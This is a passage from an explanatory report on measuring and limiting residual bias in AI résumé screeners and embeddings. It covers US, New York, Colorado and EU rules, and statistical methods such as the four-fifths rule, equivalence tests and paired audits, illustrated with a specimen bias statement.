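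The finding is about classifiers, not word vectors or other representations, and partial treatment was not the best option in most of the combinations. In a follow-up test on census data, increasing the strength of reweighing changed little. A second method, designed for a different measure of fairness, made fairness worse as its strength increased, and a third improved fairness but reduced accuracy. Developers therefore have to find the right strength by testing on new data.

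This is a reason to debias less during training, not to accept more bias in the decisions that follow. If the employer measured version C's zero gap on its training résumés, C could have a larger gap than B among new applicants. Even someone who wanted no avoidable bias might then have reason to choose B.

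## What limits do laws and standards set on remaining bias?

Laws and technical standards set few numerical limits on bias, and none of the main ones limits the bias of a representation. They regulate decisions, or the steps developers and employers take before making them. The best-known numerical test is the four-fifths rule, a 1978 guideline for US employers under which a selection process is suspect if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, withdrew its hiring guidelines in December 2026, but the statute behind them remains in force.

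| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Numerical limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act | In force | None | Employment practices and their results |
| Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule | Withdrawn by the EEOC | Ratio of 0.8, as a rule of thumb | Selection rates |
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | None | Audits of selection or scoring rates |
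| Colorado SB 26-189 | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | None | Notices, records and consumer rights |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Originally due in August 2026; political agreement to delay | None | Data used to build high-risk systems |
| NIST SP 1270, ISO/IEC TS 12791, IEEE 7003 | Published, voluntary | None | Methods and processes |

### The four-fifths rule

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted jointly. It uses the impact ratio:

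$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{r_a}{r_{\max}}$$

Here $r_a$ is the share of applicants from group $a$ whom the employer selects, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest such share for any group. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (also called disparate impact), in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. The 0.8 threshold was never strict, since a smaller difference could still count as adverse impact if it was both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if it was based on small numbers.

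The impact ratio doesn't depend on who is qualified, so the four-fifths rule in effect limits how far selection rates can depart from demographic parity. The hypothetical program that invited 49 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women satisfied equalized odds, but it fails the rule because its impact ratio is 0.73. The employer could argue that more of the men were qualified, but under US law that argument comes later, as part of the employer's defence.

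### When the ratio and the significance test disagree

Courts also ask whether chance could explain a difference. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 case about jury selection, the Supreme Court remarked that a social scientist would doubt chance if the difference exceeded two or three standard deviations. For two selection rates $r_1$ and $r_0$, in groups of $n_1$ and $n_0$ applicants, the number of standard deviations is approximately

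$$z=\frac{r_1-r_0}{\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}}$$

where $r$ is the selection rate for everyone together. If $z$ is above 1.96, the p-value is below 0.05. For very small groups, it is better to count the possible outcomes exactly, as in the second row of this table.

| Selected in group 1 | Selected in group 2 | Gap, points | Impact ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
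| 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | 9 | 0.82 | 0.00005 |
| 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 20 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 275 of 1,000 (27.5%) | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 5 of 1,000 (0.5%) | 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.00002 |
| 50,000 of 100,000 (50%) | 49,500 of 100,000 (49.5%) | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The employer in the first row passes the four-fifths rule, although chance would almost never produce such a large difference. The employer with ten applicants per group has a ratio far below 0.8, but selecting one fewer person from group 1 and one more from group 2 would make the rates equal. A small employer could therefore fail the rule by chance, or discriminate for years without producing a statistically significant difference in selection rates.

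The third and fourth rows have the same gap in percentage points, and in both, 25 fewer people from group 2 get through. Members of group 2 have 92% of the other group's chance when about three in ten applicants succeed, but only 17% when success is rare. Both cases would meet a limit of three percentage points, but only the 30% and 27.5% case meets the four-fifths rule.

Relying on statistical significance alone creates the opposite problem, because even a trivial gap becomes significant with enough applicants. In the last row, the gap is half a percentage point and the ratio is 0.99, yet the p-value is below the usual threshold.

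The ratio also changes if one counts rejections instead of selections. Suppose that 99.5% of one group and 98% of another pass a drug test. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.98, but people in the second group are four times as likely to fail and perhaps lose their jobs. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a similar dispute over a hair drug test for police officers. Nearly all Black and white officers had passed, but the court accepted the statistically significant difference in pass rates as initial proof of disparate impact and declined to let the four-fifths rule override it.

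### Business necessity and the alternative practice

A disparity alone doesn't make an employer liable under Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the statute's three steps. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

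In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues that this law already covers AI screening, because its test for any screening device is whether the device measures what the job requires. But a program that reproduces past managers' biased ratings could look job-related if the employer measures good work by those ratings.

Of the three hypothetical résumé screeners, version A invited 36% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.83, so it passes the four-fifths rule. With 1,000 applicants of each sex, however, the difference has a p-value of 0.004, which a rejected woman could cite as evidence of discrimination. The employer would then have to defend the program as job-related. If it did, she could propose version B as an alternative, which has a ratio of 0.94 but is 89% accurate, compared with 90% for version A.

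Whether B counts as an alternative depends on how strictly a court reads "equally effective". Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers were supposed to prefer the procedure with less adverse impact when two were "substantially equally valid", which could well cover a difference of one percentage point. The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that an alternative doesn't qualify if it is less effective, more burdensome or more costly, and that the employer should win if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable. Version A would probably survive a legal challenge on that reading. Black and colleagues propose a general duty to search for alternatives, on moral and legal grounds, but neither reading imposes one.

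### Federal enforcement since April 2025

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 aimed to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC later decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the Uniform Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional.

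OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Labor Department also rescinded the federal contractor rules that contained the guidelines, effective October 26, 2026, HR Daily Advisor reports.

On December 8, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies with at least 100 workers to report the race and sex of their employees each year. It also rescinded its nearly 50-year-old guidelines on evaluating hiring and promotion, according to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The rescission matches the agency's published plan, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins described in July. The agency planned to withdraw the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027, and to deal separately with the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity.

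Title VII remains in force despite these changes. Crowell & Moring notes that the June opinion does not have the force of law, and Ogletree Deakins expects private plaintiffs and state agencies to keep bringing disparate-impact claims. Because the four-fifths rule was only ever a guideline, courts can still consider it. But employers have lost an official method for showing that a test is valid, and it is unclear how much weight judges will give a method the EEOC has withdrawn.

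The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear liability will make decisions by race to balance the numbers. It relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was illegal discrimination. The opinion also objects to the guidelines' paperwork requirements, under which a study showing that a test predicts job performance had to document 34 "essential" items.

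The concern about race-based decisions is legitimate, but the opinion's reading of the statute seems weak. The opinion treats a practice as a business necessity if it is rational, convenient or helpful, and presumes that practices are job-related. A practice can be convenient without being necessary, and the statute requires the employer to prove that it is job-related. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) objects that the analysis ignores more than fifty years of settled law and what Congress intended when it amended Title VII in 1991.

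Ending the demographic reports will make some discrimination harder to detect. Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against the change, cited a waste company with about 50 employees whose reports showed only one woman over four years. But the reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could never show a screening program's impact ratio, which requires the employer's own applicant records.

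### Can debiasing itself break the law?

An employer who adjusts decisions to close a gap may violate a different part of Title VII, which forbids using race or sex to alter employment test results or set different cut-offs. It would therefore be risky to start from version B and then invite ten more women and ten fewer men because of their sex.

Changing the representation before anyone applies is easier to defend. A fitted LEACE edit, for example, applies the same formula to every résumé and doesn't require the applicant's sex as an input. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. That supports comparing versions A and B during development and choosing B.

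According to the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, an action that is neutral on its face is still intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On a broad reading, this could include choosing a debiased model because it selects more Black applicants. But the opinion keeps the rule that an employer may be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact, and an employer can't identify such an alternative without comparing results by group. An employer who chooses a debiased model should therefore record any other reasons for the choice, such as evidence that the old model penalised irrelevant features.

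### Audits in New York and notices in Colorado

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, though the figure could help someone suing under another law.

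If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the city's rules define a group's scoring rate as the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. This definition can hide disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the women's average is 0.15 standard deviations lower.

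| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 53% | 47% | 0.89 |
| Score that 30% of men exceed | 30% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Score that 3% of men exceed | 3% | 2.1% | 0.70 |

The audit would report a ratio of 0.89. An employer who used the same program on the same applicants but interviewed only the highest scorers would have a ratio of 0.70.

Colorado passed a broader law but replaced it before its duties took effect. The 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", without defining an acceptable amount of it. The state postponed the law until June 30, 2026, and the attorney general said he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, in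 May 2026.

Colorado's new AI law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It still requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers rights, when an automated tool materially influences an important decision. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Other discrimination laws still apply to employers in Colorado, but the state's AI law will no longer require them to look for bias.

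### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, which include programs that screen job applicants. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. They must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

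Article 10 doesn't require zero bias or set a particular ratio. Developers have to decide which measures are appropriate and be able to justify them to regulators. Under strict conditions, the article also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when they need it to detect and correct bias. This matters for concept erasure because methods such as LEACE can only be fitted using data from people whose protected attribute is known.

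These duties were due to apply to hiring systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. Goodwin reports that the EU institutions reached a political agreement on a delay in May 2026. Such an agreement has no legal effect until the institutions formally adopt and publish it, so the deadline that binds developers is the one in the published amendment. The EU's laws against discrimination already apply to employers who use AI, and postponing Article 10 doesn't suspend them.

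### What the technical standards ask for

The technical standards mostly aim to manage bias, not eliminate it. NIST SP 1270, published by the US standards agency in 2022, accepts that no AI system can have zero risk of bias. It distinguishes systemic bias in institutions, human bias in how people judge and use a system's output, and statistical bias in data and models. Concept erasure addresses only statistical bias. Even if gender were perfectly erased from the vectors, a recruiter could still ignore the program's recommendations when they favour women.

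ISO/IEC TS 12791, an international specification from 2024, describes ways to treat unwanted bias throughout a system's life. It covers classification and regression, the prediction of categories and numbers, so it is easier to apply to a résumé screener than to word vectors published without a task in mind.

Under IEEE 7003, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, developers should keep a "bias profile" that records how they considered bias from design to use. They should identify who might be affected, check whether the data represent those people, and watch for changes after release. The profile could show whether a developer chose a tolerance for bias before or after seeing the results. But the standard doesn't set a general limit on remaining bias, so a developer could follow the process carefully and still end up with a large gap.

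### What follows for suppliers of embeddings

None of these rules sets an acceptable WEAT score or probe accuracy for a company that publishes general-purpose vectors. The company also cannot work out in advance whether its customers will meet a rule about outcomes. In the bell-curve example, an employer who invites 30% of men passes the four-fifths rule and one who invites 3% fails it, although both use the same scores.

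In the United States, legal responsibility falls mainly on the organisation that makes the decision. Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes. Companies that sell complete screening tools may also be liable. In 2024, a federal court in California allowed *Mobley v. Workday* to proceed on the theory that Workday, a software company, acted as an agent of the employers who used its tools. The same argument would probably be harder to make against a supplier whose vectors are only one component of a tool, because it is further from the hiring decision.

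The EU AI Act deals more directly with suppliers of components. Article 25 requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the system's developer about the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. This could include details of the text used to train an embedding model and the supplier's bias tests. Suppliers who release components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The separate duties for general-purpose models probably don't apply to most embedding models either, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines focus on models that can generate text, speech, images or video, and embedding models only produce vectors.

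The developer of a hiring system that uses free word vectors may therefore have to assess the vectors for bias even though their supplier has no duty to give the developer any information. Suppliers could help by publishing their bias tests, including the measures, word lists and groups they used. The developer would still have to measure selection rates in the finished system, at the cut-off the employer will use.

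## How can one show that remaining bias is within a limit?

To show that remaining bias is within a limit, one has to measure it precisely enough to rule out bias above that limit. The right tool is an equivalence test. Finding no statistically significant difference is not enough, because a test on a small sample can miss a large bias. Passing an equivalence test covers only the measure, people and uses tested, so a claim about remaining bias has to state them.

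### Why "no significant difference" proves little

Version B of the hypothetical résumé screener invited 340 of 1,000 men and 320 of 1,000 women. The p-value for that difference is 0.34, so the employer could truthfully report no significant difference. But if the screener had invited 350 men and 310 women, a gap of four percentage points, the difference would still not have been significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06).

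Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, point out that a non-significant result can mean either that no difference large enough to matter exists or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal it. In one of their examples, the heart rates of two small groups differ with a p-value of 0.28. They had chosen a limit of three beats per minute, and the data do not rule out a larger difference, so the result does not show that heart rate "did not differ".

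If a statistically non-significant result counted as proof of fairness, an employer could pass by testing fewer people, and an employer with a very large applicant pool could fail because of a trivial gap.

### Turning the test around

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as the tolerance, and the program passes only if the data contradict that assumption. Drug regulators have long used this method. To show that two drugs are equivalent, a company must show that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the drug levels they produce in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) recommends the same approach for fairness audits because it makes the firm prove that it complies.

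The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. One tries to rule out a gap of $+\tau$ or more, where $\tau$ is the tolerance, and the other a gap of $-\tau$ or less. Running each at the 5% level is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the tolerance. For two independent groups with selection rates $r_1$ and $r_0$, that interval is approximately

$$(r_1-r_0)\pm1.645\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1}+\frac{r_0(1-r_0)}{n_0}}$$

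Someone who only wants to know whether women are at a disadvantage can run just the test against the upper limit, an option that *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) also describes.

Suppose a program interviews about 30% of applicants, the observed gap is 1 percentage point in men's favour, and the tolerance is 2.5 points.

| Résumés per group | 90% interval for the gap, points | Within 2.5 points? |
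|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −1.4 to 3.4 | Not shown |
| 5,050 | −0.5 to 2.5 | Only just |
| 11,500 | 0.0 to 2.0 | Yes |

With 2,000 résumés per group, the claim fails because the true gap could plausibly be as large as 3.4 points. The number needed per group is about

$$n=\frac{2r(1-r)\times1.645^2}{(\tau-\text{gap})^2}=\frac{0.42\times2.706}{0.015^2}\approx5{,}050$$

But with 5,050 per group, a program whose true gap is 1 point would fail about half the time, because the observed gap would be larger than 1 point. Huang and Hooker's formula allows for this. For an 80% chance of passing, it replaces 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which raises the number needed to about 11,500 per group. If the true gap were 2 points, the employer would need about 104,000 per group. It can therefore be easier to reduce a bias well below the limit than to prove that it is just inside.

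A program that doesn't pass hasn't necessarily broken the limit. Huang and Hooker use three verdicts: pass if the interval lies entirely inside the tolerance, fail if it lies entirely outside, and insufficient information otherwise. A regulator who wants to penalise a firm needs evidence for a fail. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops a test for this, which certifies a violation only when the lower confidence limit is above the tolerance. With 2,000 résumés per group, an observed gap below about 0.1 points would pass, one above 4.9 would prove a violation, and anything in between would be inconclusive.

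### Why pairs can need fewer résumés

Much of the uncertainty in these examples comes from differences between the résumés in the two groups. An auditor can avoid it by giving the program each résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Gao and colleagues used this design, in which only pairs that get two different answers carry information about the gap. If $b$ of $n$ pairs get an invitation only under the man's name and $c$ only under the woman's, the gap is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

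$$\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In their race audit, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, 2,000 pairs would include 116 with different answers. If 68 of them favoured the man and 48 the woman, the gap would again be 1 point, but its upper limit would be 1.9 instead of 3.4, and the program would pass. About 700 pairs would be just enough to pass. Pairing helps less when the answers differ more often. If the two answers were unrelated, 42% of pairs would differ and pairing would not help.

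Pairs are not always independent. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job posting, so they also calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole postings. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for paired data and for clustered data like these. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If the standard error in the example were twice as large, the upper limit would be 2.8 points and the program would not pass.

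A paired test also answers a narrower question, because a program that ignores the name can still invite men and women at different rates.

### What a claim has to specify

A claim such as "our system's bias is within 2.5 points" can be checked only if it specifies the protected attribute, the groups compared, and how the tester determined who belonged to each group. It also has to specify the measure, the population, the use and the cut-off, because changing any of them can change whether the claim is true, as earlier examples showed. A claim about information in the vectors has to list the predictors tried, and a claim about a system that takes written instructions has to list the prompts.

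The claim should also include the size of the tolerance, who chose it and why. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) compares 95% intervals for differences in error rates with a tolerance of 5 points. Anterior, a health-care company, considered this the smallest difference that mattered in that work, but patients might have chosen another number. An employer who sets the tolerance after seeing the data can nearly always pass. For example, the test with 2,000 résumés per group would have passed with a 5-point tolerance. Huang and Hooker therefore require auditors to fix every choice in advance and record the model version.

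### What each check can miss

A probe tests whether the vectors reveal an attribute, while the other checks below concern what happens when someone uses them.

| Check | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on new people | Little information that this probe can find | Nonlinear patterns |
| Several nonlinear probes | Little that these probes can find with this much data | Other predictors, or the same ones with more data |
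| Probes within each task label | Little conditional leakage to these probes | Leaks in combinations with few examples |
| New final layer trained on uncorrected data | Retraining for this task does not restore the bias | Other tasks, or retraining of the whole model |
| Prompts and cut-offs from real use | A small gap in these settings | Settings that nobody tried |
| Intersectional groups, such as Black women | A small gap for these combinations | Groups too small to measure |
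| Repetition after the population or model changes | The claim still holds | Changes since the last test |

A fair probe test needs three separate sets of people, one to fit the debiasing method, one to train the probes and one to test them. He et al. kept these sets apart, but their procedure for choosing between a linear probe and a neural network sometimes picked the weaker one. For one medical image model, the chosen probes had an AUC of 0.648 within a diagnosis, while the neural network alone reached 0.731. It is safer to report results for every probe, and for each task label separately, because an average across labels can hide a leak in one label.

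The way data are mapped also affects what an auditor notices. In *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair*, Bingham, Arussy and Aran (2026) made simplified maps of survey and census records from which they had withheld attributes such as age and income. In one kind of map, a single coordinate had a correlation of up to 0.85 with a withheld attribute. With five more common methods, no linear combination of the coordinates had a correlation above 0.44. An auditor who used only the common methods would have underestimated how much the records still revealed.

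Passing or failing a probe test does not prove that decisions are fair or unfair. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine language models 620 invented résumés that had no names and listed English as the only language. Some résumés included a paragraph about community work or interests that hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time, but the average suitability scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

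The yes-or-no decisions in that study were less informative, because most models shortlisted everyone. A program that accepts nearly all applicants can't have a large gap in selection rates, so its result is weak evidence about a job with few places. This is another reason, besides the failures of simple prompts described earlier, to test with the employer's real prompt and cut-off. The answer format also affects the result. When Chen and Xiao forced the models to choose between two résumés, the selection rate for minority candidates appeared to be only 0.39 times that of Anglo candidates. When they allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs as ties. They attribute the low ratio to the forced choice, since the models strongly favoured whichever résumé came first. Allowing ties might hide a slight preference, though, so it is best to test with the format the employer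 will use.

If anyone may retrain the final layer, the tester should retrain it before measuring bias, since retraining can bring back much of the bias. Intersectional groups need their own test because gaps between them can cancel out when race and gender are tested separately. Suppose a program invites 35% of Black men and white women but 25% of Black women and white men, and the four groups are equally large. Men and women then have the same rate, and so do Black and white applicants. Karvonen and Marks did not test such combinations, so the low remaining gaps they found for race and for gender don't rule out larger gaps between intersectional groups.

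Changes in prevalence can alter a gap even if the program stays the same, and updates can alter the program. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a useful safeguard for comparing versions, which is to first compare two samples from the same model. The true difference between them is zero, so if the test finds a difference, the test is faulty.

### Many groups, many tests

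Each extra comparison adds a chance of error, but the correction needed depends on the claim. If an employer claims that all ten of its comparisons are within tolerance and requires each to pass at the 5% level, it needs no correction. If one gap is actually too large, the employer will wrongly support its claim only if that comparison passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues, 2025) describes how equivalence tests for generic drugs already work this way when a drug must match the original on several measures.

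Good programs fail more often when they must pass every comparison, a problem that *Sample size determination for a specific region in multiregional clinical trials* describes for drug trials with several required outcomes. If ten independent comparisons each have an 80% chance of passing, the chance that all ten pass is 11%. To raise that chance to 80%, the employer in the example would need about 25,000 résumés per group instead of 11,500.

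A correction is necessary if the employer announces whichever comparisons pass. If ten gaps are all exactly at the tolerance and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes by mistake is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. At 0.5% per test, the example needs about 12,400 résumés per group instead of 5,050. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9 and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. TC-LEACE's improvement on the celebrity photographs was not significant after Holm's correction. Because He and colleagues ran twelve tests, its p-values rose from between 0.014 and 0.039 to between 0.056 and 0.109.

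An auditor searching hundreds of groups for violations may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Tang and colleagues combine with their test. It allows a few false alarms but limits their expected share among the groups flagged.

Repeated testing causes the same problem. A program exactly at the tolerance has a 46% chance of passing at least one of twelve independent monthly tests. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) addresses audits that check a tolerance repeatedly as data arrive. If developers choose the version with the smallest gap out of many, they need to test it on new data, because its gap is probably small partly by luck.

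### A specimen statement

Suppose the employer tests version B again on a larger group of applicants. Its statement of residual bias could look like this example, which uses invented results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and use | Version B, without retraining; ranks résumés for office jobs and selects the top 30% for interview |
| Attribute and groups | Sex, as stated on the application form; men and women |
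| Population | 12,000 men and 12,000 women who applied between January and June 2026, none of whose résumés the developers had used |
| Main measures | Difference and ratio of interview rates |
| Tolerance | At most 2.5 points either way, and a ratio of at least 0.90; the employer chose both before the test, after consulting applicants |
| Rule | Both 90% intervals must lie inside the tolerance |
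| Other checks | Three kinds of probe, a retrained final layer, a stricter cut-off and one intersectional comparison |

The employer then reports every result, including the unfavourable ones.

| Comparison | Observed result | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview rates, men and women | 30.5% and 29.5%, gap 1.0 point | 0.0 to 2.0 | Pass |
| Ratio of those rates | 0.97 | 0.94 to 1.00 | Pass |
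| Ratio if only the top 10% get interviews | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.96 | Insufficient information |
| True-positive rates, 400 qualified people of each sex | 84% and 82%, gap 2.0 points | −2.4 to 6.4 | Insufficient information |
| White men and Black women (8,000 and 1,200 people) | 30.5% and 29.5%, gap 1.0 point | −1.3 to 3.3 | Insufficient information |
| Interview rates after retraining the final layer on old hiring decisions | Gap 5.8 points | 4.8 to 6.8 | Fail |
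| Probes for sex | AUC 0.53 linear, 0.71 neural network, 0.69 within qualification groups | Not calculated | No claim of erasure |

The difference in interview rates between men and women is probably within the employer's limits for applicants like these at the 30% cut-off. A program with a true gap of 2.5 points or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time.

The statement doesn't establish whether qualified women have the same chance as qualified men, whether Black women are at a disadvantage, or whether the program is acceptable for jobs with fewer places. Sex can still be inferred from the vectors, and anyone who retrains the final layer on the old decisions should expect a gap above the limit. The employer would have to repeat the test if it changed the model, recruited for other kinds of job or began to attract different applicants. The statement also can't show that 2.5 points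 is a fair limit, but applicants can learn from it who chose that number, and can object.
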